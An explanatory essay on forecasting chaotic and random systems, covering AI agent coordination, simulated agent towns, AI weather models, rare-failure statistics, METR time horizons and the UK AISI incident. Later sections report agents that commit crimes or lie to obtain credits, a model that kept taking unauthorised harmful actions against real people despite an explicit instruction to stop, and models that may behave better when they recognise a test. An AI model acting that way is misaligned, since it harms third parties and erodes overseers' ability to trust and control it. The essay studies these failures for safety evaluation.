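*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why such a risk is hard for any one firm to manage. Its framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them and failures appear across whole populations of agents. With each tier, more of the necessary controls lie outside the organisation that deploys an agent.

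Each of the 100 firms could test its own agent thoroughly and find only that it had a 10 percent chance of selling. Only a body that compared the agents across firms could discover the correlation. A stock market belongs to the second tier, where such a body exists. The exchange could pause E-Mini trading for everyone, which no trader could do. After the crash, regulators and exchanges also introduced a five-minute pause in any covered share whose price moves by 10 percent within five minutes.

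### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

Agents that see one another's choices can agree even when they have no reason to prefer either option. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested groups of up to 1,000 language-model agents. Half the agents started with one meaningless label, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". A program then repeatedly picked a random agent, showed it the other agents' current choices and asked which label it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

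Let m be the lead of the first option, as a share of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support it, m = (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that tend to line up with one another.

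With a 30–20 split and β = 0.5, the next agent has a 55 percent chance of joining the majority. That is less than the majority's current 60 percent share, so the lead tends to shrink. With β = 3, the chance is 77 percent and the lead tends to grow. The threshold between shrinking and growing is β = 1. Near an even split, the lead changes on average in proportion to e^((β−1)t), where t counts rounds in which each agent chooses about once.

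Small differences between two groups grow exponentially only until most agents agree. This is tipping rather than chaos, as in a committee whose members all back whichever option is leading.

Complete agreement requires a majority force β greater than 1. Even in a unanimous group, the next agent picks the other option with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents would have about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number is less than one if β is above ½ ln N, which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive for full coordination. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. With β = 2, a group of 1,000 would usually have about 18 dissenters. Above the threshold, the time needed to reach full agreement grows only logarithmically with group size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group in practice never fully agrees.

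In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could agree. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The time GPT-4 Turbo took to agree in a group of 1,000 comes from a single run.

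*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes these limits to how well an agent can read a long list. A strong majority, such as 75 percent to 25 percent, had the same effect at every group size, and only weak majorities became harder to detect in longer lists. But De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference in how well the models counted entries in shorter and longer lists. Replacing the list with a tally, such as "510 to 490", might settle the question. If large groups then agreed as easily as small ones, the limit would come from how the experiment presents the choices.

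The formula predicts whether a group will agree, but it can't predict which option the group will choose. The group starts evenly split, and the researchers swapped the labels at random to cancel out any small preference for one of them, so each option should win about half the time. The winner depends on the order in which the program picks agents and on the random draws in their answers.

A small lead at the start would make the winner much easier to predict. With 1,000 agents and β = 3.75, the value at which the magnet model matches GPT-4 Turbo's agreement times, random early choices shift the lead by the equivalent of about 1/√(N(β − 1)), or 0.019, which is 19 votes. By this estimate, an option that starts ahead by 510 to 490 wins about 85 percent of the time, and one that starts ahead by 530 to 470 wins more than 99 percent of the time. A forecaster who counts the votes after about one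 round could therefore often name the winner.

Real choices are rarely between interchangeable options. When the researchers labelled the options "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes", and swapping the labels did not remove the bias. In such a case, the model's preference may be enough to predict the winner before any agent votes. The experiment also had no rewards, consequences or tasks to divide. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying that the experiment shows "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

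### Fifteen days in five simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools for moving, talking, trading, voting and breaking the law. Ten agents lived in each of five copies of the town for 15 days. They had to earn energy to survive and could pass proposals with 70 percent of the vote. Explicit rules banned theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents' roles, the rules and the starting conditions were the same in every town.

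The survival figures below are from the paper, and the crime counts are from the company's blog post, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*:

| Model | Agents left after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |

The paper's breakdown for the mixed town adds up to only 237 crimes, and neither document explains the difference. Although the Claude town recorded no crimes, Akkil and colleagues checked messages against account records and found 18 cases in which an agent there asked others for credits by falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town.

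The developers report that they ran each configuration "several times" and that the numbers varied between runs while the general outcome stayed the same. They do not say how many runs they did, and all the published figures come from one representative run per town. Fortune (2026) described the study as five simulations, which would mean one run for each model.

The number of runs matters because a single run can't separate a model's usual behaviour from chance. Suppose two models have three runs each, and all three towns survive with one model while all three die out with the other. If the model made no difference, a split this clean would still occur in 2 of 20 equally likely arrangements, or 10 percent of the time. With five runs each, it would occur in 2 of 252, or less than 1 percent of the time. The developers' statement that outcomes were consistent is evidence that the model matters,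 but nobody can calculate how strong that evidence is without the number of runs.

The contrast between the towns is also not an example of sensitive dependence, because changing the model changes the system's rule and not just its starting state. Testing for sensitive dependence requires comparing runs of the same model. If those runs always ended in the same general way, a forecaster who had seen one Grok town collapse could expect the next to collapse too, even if they couldn't predict the number of crimes.

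Akkil and colleagues suggest that the first few days may be enough to predict how a town will end, since the outcomes were essentially fixed within the first week. But two of the five towns had no agents left by then, so the first week already included their end. Testing the idea would require predicting the outcomes of new runs, preferably all with the same model, because if the models differed, a forecaster could do just as well by knowing which one each town used.

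In the mixed town, Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4 percent of their actions, compared with 4.6 percent in the Grok town. Claude agents committed three crimes there and none in their own town. The researchers take this as a sign that agents adapt to the norms around them. But the mixed town had only two or three agents of each model, and agents with the same model could behave very differently. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes counted in the paper, and the third committed three. Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off, and the researchers suggest this may reflect saturation or growing restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents died at the time crime levelled off, according to the blog post.

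## Learned weather models and the missing butterfly effect

A test for chaos in a market or in an agent's work often has to run in a simulation, where the result depends on whether small differences grow as they do in reality. Among chaotic systems, scientists have checked this most closely for weather. Neural networks trained on past weather now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures, but most of them handle very small errors quite differently from the physics-based models.

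### How the networks step forward

A physics-based weather model solves the equations of fluid motion in steps of seconds or minutes. An AI weather model is a neural network N that turns the state of the global atmosphere, x, directly into the state a fixed interval later:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)).

The interval Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. For a ten-day forecast with a 24-hour step, the program runs the network ten times, using each output as the next input. Developers train N on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The trained network is itself a dynamical system, so its Lyapunov exponent can differ from the atmosphere's.

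To measure error growth, researchers start several runs from slightly different states and follow how far their winds spread apart. The usual measure is the difference kinetic energy,

D = var(u) + var(v),

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds and the variance is taken across the runs. Some researchers use half this value. If the differences in wind become ten times larger, D becomes a hundred times larger.

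### Very small errors

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Tobias Selz and George Craig, 2023) tested one network, which later work identifies as Pangu-Weather. Very small errors did not grow rapidly at first in this network, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that weather has no limit of predictability. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) compared six AI models with ICON, a physics-based model from Germany. Every model started from the weather of 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America. Each made five runs, with starting conditions that differed by only 0.1 percent of the uncertainty in today's forecasts.

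In the most detailed version of ICON, D grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, so the differences in wind grew about 300-fold. The growth began in areas of rain and thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales. After about two days, the growth slowed to one doubling a day.

Among the AI models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed only the slow error growth from the start. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some faster early growth, but it looked like numerical noise and was unconnected to rain. When Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM from graphics processors to ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. Much of it therefore came from the same kind of rounding that makes two runs of a language model differ.

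Selz and Craig then reduced the starting differences from 100 percent to 0.1 percent of today's uncertainty and measured how long D took to reach a quarter of its eventual maximum. In ICON, this time levelled off at 12 to 13 days, as Lorenz's 1969 argument predicts. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, it kept rising by about the same amount with each tenfold reduction, as the horizon formula predicts for a constant growth rate. In GraphCast and NeuralGCM, it also levelled off, at about 15 to 17 days, but only because of the noise.

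From the second day on, errors grew at similar rates in all the models. The missing growth therefore matters little for today's forecasts, which start with much larger errors. Selz and Craig cite an earlier estimate that the butterfly effect becomes dominant only when the starting uncertainty falls to about a tenth of its present size. The learned models were compared with another model because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a tiny change.

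### Forecasting the past

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained a second network on the same data to predict the state one step earlier. Its "backcasts" stayed useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. The researchers counted a prediction as useful while its departures from normal weather had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. They used the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large weather patterns.

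It is surprising that backcasting works at all, because friction and mixing erase small features over time. A calculation that runs backwards has to recreate those features, and any error in them grows rapidly. In a metal bar, for example, a wave-like temperature pattern with wavenumber k fades as e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how quickly the bar spreads heat. In reverse, the same pattern grows as e^(κk²t), so the exponent for a wave one tenth as long is a hundred times larger.

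In the backcasting network, small differences did not explode this way but grew at about the same modest rate forward and backward in time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same behaviour in networks that learned from a simplified climate model, so errors in the weather record cannot be the only cause. They propose that the networks learn a smoother system than the real one because the training data are coarse-grained, meaning that they leave out small and fast features.

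### What coarse-graining does to a forecast

To test this explanation, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The slow variables represent large weather patterns, and the fast ones represent small-scale processes such as clouds. The researchers had a complete record of every variable, which they would not have for real weather. They trained 12 networks of the same design, half for forecasts and half for backcasts. Some networks received only the slow variables and others received all of them, and the networks used time steps of three different lengths.

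| | Slow variables only, longest step | All variables, shortest step |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error in the slow variables | Low | About 7 times higher |
| Backcasts | Useful | Break down |
| Growth of very small differences | Steady | Very fast at first |
| Exponent measured on the slow variables | About one eighth of the true value | Close to the true value |

A tiny difference in the true system grows by a factor of e in about 5 hours, by the researchers' conversion of model time into days. The same growth takes nearly 40 hours in the network that was given only the slow variables. That network is still chaotic, and its errors grow exponentially like those in Lorenz's 1963 equations, but smaller errors do not grow at a faster rate than larger ones.

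As with the asteroid and the planets, the fastest-growing tiny errors determine the true exponent, so a model with the wrong exponent can still forecast large patterns well. The eightfold gap therefore does not mean that the real slow variables are eight times harder to forecast than the network suggests.

A small example shows how leaving something out can improve a forecast. Let a slow quantity X depend on a fast quantity y that follows the doubling map:

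X(t+1) = 0.9 X(t) + 0.1 y(t).

One forecaster knows both rules exactly and knows the starting value of y to within a millionth. This forecast is nearly perfect for the first steps. After about 20 steps, the predicted y is unrelated to the real one, and feeding it into the equation adds a new error each time. The typical error in X levels off at about 0.15.

A second forecaster replaces y with its long-run average of one half, so the rule becomes X(t+1) = 0.9 X(t) + 0.05. This forecast is worse at first, but its typical error levels off at about 0.11. At that point its mean squared error is half that of the first forecaster, because its error comes only from variation in the real y, while the first forecaster's error also includes variation in a wrongly predicted y.

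The second forecaster's model gives the better long-range forecast, but it doesn't show how far real runs diverge. In that model, any gap between two values of X shrinks by 10 percent per step, so all runs converge. Two real runs that start with the same X and with values of y a millionth apart end up about 0.15 apart.

AI weather models are a less extreme case, since the large patterns they predict are chaotic too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the models learn the average effect of small processes on large ones without inheriting the small processes' rapid error growth. This may help explain why 40 years of data are enough to train them. An earlier estimate of about 10^30 years assumed that forecasters would search the record for a close match to today's weather.

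### Pangu-Weather in one-hour steps

Pangu-Weather has four separate networks, which step forward 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours at a time. A forecast normally uses the 24-hour network for most of its length and the others to fill in the hours between. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. Very small differences also grew much faster in the one-hour network, starting at small scales and spreading to larger ones.

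Both changes fit the explanation, but the shorter range could have a simpler cause. A two-day forecast takes 48 runs of the one-hour network but two of the 24-hour network, and each run adds its own error. The Lorenz 96 experiments provide cleaner evidence, because adding the fast variables brought back the rapid growth even when the step length stayed the same.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in the one-hour network. The network can become unstable near the poles, and at the smallest scales its runs end up further apart than they would in real weather. The differences between runs also do not always grow fastest where it rains. They did rule out random hardware noise as the source of these differences, since runs with identical starts stayed identical.

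Selz and Craig put more weight on errors in the training data. Each reconstructed state differs from the true one by about a thousand times the size of the tiny changes in their test. A network trained to minimise its average error therefore learns to give almost the same forecast for all starting states within that range. Results from the Lorenz 96 networks suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Those networks were trained to minimise average squared error on data without such errors, yet whether the fast growth appeared still depended on what the data contained. Both causes could contribute in models of real weather.

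### Networks that generate many forecasts

Newer AI models use random numbers to produce a range of forecasts from one starting state. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with the physics-based ensemble (a set of parallel runs) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each model made 50 five-day forecasts from the June 2021 date that Selz and Craig had used.

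In all four models, the differences between forecasts shifted towards larger scales over time, as they should, and the spread grew realistically at scales of 4,000 kilometres and more. But Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales.

The evidence for that conclusion comes mainly from one model, NeuralGCM. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, the other three models and the ECMWF ensemble began with as much spread as they could reach, so their spread could not grow. NeuralGCM began with far less, and its spread did not catch up. The study is also a weaker test of the butterfly effect than the one by Selz and Craig, because it did not start from tiny differences. Selz and Craig had included GenCast, one of the same four models, and kept its random numbers fixed so that only the starting states differed.

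### Whether the two-week limit has moved

Vonich and Hakim (2025) make the strongest claim for a longer limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. For GraphCast forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted each starting state to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. This reduced the squared error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases with longer adjustment periods, forecasts of large pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and better than chance for 33 days.

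Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required data on the following weeks' weather. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist. They argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should produce a good month-long forecast. On this view, small errors may have little effect on large patterns, and the missing butterfly effect may not be a defect in the learned models.

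But the adjusted starting states may compensate for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting errors in the weather record. In Pangu-Weather, the same starting states reduced the squared error at four days by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

The follow-up paper *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) strengthened this doubt. Vonich and Hakim left the starting states unchanged and made a small adjustment to GraphCast's weights for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the starting states. A separate adjustment for each day reduced it by 87 percent. Many different corrections can therefore make the model follow a known stretch of weather, and some of them may fit that stretch too closely. Vonich and Hakim now say that this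 makes their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result more uncertain.

Forecasts of weekly averages do have some skill after two weeks. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a network to predict a compressed description of each coming week, which favours slow features such as ocean temperatures over daily detail. For land temperatures in the third week, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.29 with the actual departures from normal, compared with 0.35 for ECMWF's forecasts. By the sixth week, the network's correlation was higher, at 0.23 compared with 0.18. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation, so the skill is small. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a network that forecasts a distant date in one step instead of hundreds, with skill comparable to that of ECMWF's system for such forecasts.

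Some networks also produce realistic weather long after their forecasts have stopped matching the actual weather. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in two-year runs in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, and three of them, Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM, neither broke down nor lost the seasons. When the researchers added strong random noise to the starting state, Aurora and SFNO removed much of it before the noisy and clean runs drifted apart. Aurora even produced realistic weather when started from a picture of a cat. Realistic output therefore doesn't prove that a model treats small differences correctly.

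### Simulations of an agent's environment

Simulations used to test AI agents could have a similar problem, though this is an inference from weather models, not a finding about agents. Suppose a company trains a network on an online shop's records and uses it to test a purchasing agent. If the records contain daily totals but no individual orders or complaints, two simulated runs may stay close where two real ones would drift apart. The simulator could still forecast monthly sales well, perhaps better than one that modeled every customer.

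This works only if the small details average out. A single cloud usually has little effect on next week's large weather patterns, but a single deleted file can ruin a software project. A simulator that leaves out such events may get even the coarse outcome wrong. AI weather models struggle with extremes unlike any on record, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing small scales are part of the reason.

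Developers could check a simulator by running the paired test proposed earlier for coding agents in both the simulator and a copy of the real environment. Small changes matter most, because the weather networks agreed with physics-based models on large errors but not on tiny ones. Running pairs with no change would show whether the simulator looks suitably sensitive only because of rounding noise.

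## What can be forecast when single runs cannot

A forecaster who can't predict what one run will do may still be able to predict how often each outcome occurs over many runs. Weather services do this with an ensemble of perhaps 50 forecasts, started from slightly different states that are all consistent with the observations. If it rains on Friday in 15 of the 50, they put the chance of rain at 30 percent. One dry Friday can't show that this forecast was wrong. The forecasts are accurate if it rains on about 30 percent of the days that get a 30 percent forecast.

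### From one trajectory to a distribution

In the doubling map, an ensemble at first forecasts a single trajectory, but that forecast gradually loses precision. If 1,000 copies start spread evenly over a range one millionth wide, they still span only about a thousandth of the interval from 0 to 1 after ten steps. From about step 20 they cover the whole interval, and the ensemble gives only the long-run frequencies, which stay correct.

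Climate forecasts rely on frequencies of this kind. Nobody can forecast the weather in Berlin on 15 January ten years from now, but it will very probably be colder than on 15 July, because the seasons depend on sunlight and not on today's winds. For an AI agent, the model, its instructions, its tools and the kind of task stay the same from run to run. These mainly determine some aggregates, such as a coding agent's score over 500 problems, the average strategy in a zero-sum game, or whether a large group of agents will reach agreement.

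The frequency of an outcome in test runs carries over to future runs only if the system stays the same, the test runs start from situations like those in actual use, and there are enough test runs. Of these conditions, only the number of runs can be settled by calculation. In n independent runs, the observed frequency of an outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a probability of 30 percent and 50 runs, this is 6.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes 2,100 runs.

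### Failures that have not happened yet

Rare failures need far more runs. Suppose an agent completes n independent test runs without a certain failure. If the failure has probability p per run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so after n clean runs the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million clean runs. If each run lasts an hour, 1,000 agents working in parallel would need 125 days to complete them.

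Tests usually cover far fewer runs than the deployment that follows. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 tests. If customers then start 100,000 runs, it will happen about 100 times.

A record with no failures also doesn't show whether any of the successes came close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such near misses to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. If this chance is one in 1,000, a single test of the query will almost certainly look safe.

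The method extrapolates from the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) often shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold, and they fitted this relation to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. For example, if one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-4, then −log Q(n) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, one query in 10,000 will exceed 10^-2.7, or 0.2 percent, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10^-1.8, or 1.7 percent. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, explains why many distributions behave like this.

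Tests of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and Claude models from 2024. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten in 86 percent of cases. Across all the sizes tested, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

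Forecasts of misaligned choices were more accurate. Jones and colleagues gave a model many different standing instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

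All these forecasts assume that the queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distributions differ, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. They also worked mostly with short, fixed answers, whose probability a program can calculate from the model's token scores. An agent's run also depends on tool outputs and other people's replies, so a researcher would usually have to repeat the run many times to estimate its chance of failure.

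*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar idea to 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. For example, if 99.9 percent of queries are below the threshold, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it. Estimates from 30 percent of the queries reliably predicted this chance for the other 70 percent. But if paraphrases of the same query landed in both parts, the test was easier than predicting the risk of entirely new queries.

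### Success by task length

An agent's success rate also varies with the length of the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks that mostly involve software and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against that time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which its fitted success rate is 50 percent.

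This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, and projecting this growth doesn't require forecasting any single run.

The trend in time horizons is less sensitive to measurement problems than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if the recorded human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

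A well-measured trend can still change. METR earlier estimated that AI time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. A tenfold increase in task length also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

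The benchmark tasks may also not represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster could predict benchmark results correctly and still badly misjudge what an agent will be able to do at work.

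### What a 27-hour horizon means for reliability

An even chance of success is too low for most uses, so a forecaster also needs the length of task at which an agent is reliable. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that the task requires. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

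S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. It also describes how long two runs stay together when they have a constant chance of splitting at every token. Here, failure takes the place of the split. An agent with a 27-hour horizon has about a 2.5 percent chance of failing in each hour of the task. The longest task it completes with probability S takes 27 × log₂(1/S) hours. For 99 percent, this is 27 × 0.0145 hours, or about 23 minutes.

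METR fits a different curve, called log-logistic, in which S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Both curves can have the same 50 percent horizon and still give very different results for high reliability. The last column uses β = 0.8 as an illustration:

| Success rate | Longest task with constant hazard | Longest task with log-logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
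| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 17 seconds |

Few benchmark tasks are short enough and repeated often enough to measure a 99.9 percent success rate directly, so the bottom rows depend heavily on the choice of curve.

In later data, success rates fell more slowly for long tasks than the constant-hazard formula predicts, and in February 2026 Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the success curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape.

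Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and that the hazard on every task is constant. Average success is then 75 percent for one-hour tasks, 47 percent for ten-hour tasks and 44 percent for twenty-hour tasks. The curve drops steeply and then flattens because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, and the slow decline after that comes from the easy ones. The same shape could be mistaken for agents becoming safer after the first few hours.

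Running the same task more than once helps to separate the two explanations. With a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Requiring two independent runs to both succeed also squares it. Requiring two successes should therefore have the same effect as doubling the task's length, and requiring four the same effect as quadrupling it. This holds even for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length.

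The measured effect is smaller. In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, the horizon for four successes out of four was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one success, so repeated runs of a task agree more often than they would if hazards were constant. In Zhao's own analysis of two METR data releases, none of the main tests gave clear evidence of a declining hazard for any model. The results pointed to a rising hazard for the five most capable models in the older release and for nine of the ten most capable in the newer one. When Zhao limited the newer release to tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the results pointed to a rising hazard for none of those ten.

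The hazard might rise because mistakes compound during a run. But the data would look the same if the difficulty of tasks for an AI grew faster than the time they take humans, or if runs that started together had shared a technical fault. Zhao notes that METR never observes the same task at several lengths, which would be needed to tell the first two explanations apart.

Forecasters can use the agreement between runs even without an explanation for it. When METR ran a model repeatedly on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent predicted for independent runs. A forecaster can therefore learn more from a few trial runs of a task than from its length.

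### Turning one incident into a rate

A single incident gives little information about how often such incidents happen. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorised, potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations outside the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* counted such actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, for its model Claude Mythos 5. With so few runs, the model's true rate could plausibly be about 10 to 36 percent.

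AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the most serious run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from the agent's own summary of its work just before a key step, removed misleading wording from it, and let the model continue with a simulated internet so that it could do no harm. They also added between 0 and 16 clarifications that the target was a real person with no part in the test. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, with 25 replays for each.

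With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the harmful conduct in all 25 replays. By the 3/n rule, its chance of stopping from that point was at most about 12 percent. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to proceed, it continued in 3 of 25 replays, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 31 percent.

The rate is much higher in the replays than in the original runs, where it was 21 percent, because the replays start so late. Chance may have influenced whether a run reached that point, but it hardly affected whether the agent continued from there. Replaying the run from several earlier points would show when the outcome became likely.

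Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which each model reached the most serious stage of the unauthorised conduct:

| Model | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
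| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

These rates apply to scenarios that the researchers designed to resemble the incident, not to ordinary use. Zero cases in 300 runs would put Opus 5.5's rate in such scenarios below 1 percent if the runs were independent. But the runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If the scenario decides the outcome, there are only 100 independent observations and the upper limit is 3 percent.

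Some models may also have behaved differently because they recognised the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while newer Claude models raised this possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate may not hold in real systems either.

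### When past frequencies mislead

A frequency measured in one environment may not apply in another. GPT-5.5 never reached the most serious stage in AISI's scenarios, but when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning rather than the harm it would do. Its rate might not be zero in an environment with fewer obstacles. Replacing the model, its tools or its instructions can also invalidate a measured rate.

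A forecaster who watches only one run of a system with several attractors can be misled, even if the run is long. Suppose that 70 percent of runs settle into a state in which an agent's maintenance keeps a database accurate, and 30 percent into one in which small errors accumulate. If each run stays in the state it settles into, a forecaster could observe an accurate database 10,000 times in one run and learn nothing about the other 30 percent of runs. Estimating how often each state occurs requires many separate runs. The average over all runs is also a poor guide, because it describes a partly accurate database that no run produces.

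Even when a forecast gets the failure rate exactly right, correlated copies, such as the agents that shared one model across the 100 firms, may all fail on the same day after years without a failure. To estimate the chance of such a day, a forecaster has to count independent triggering events rather than copies or runs.

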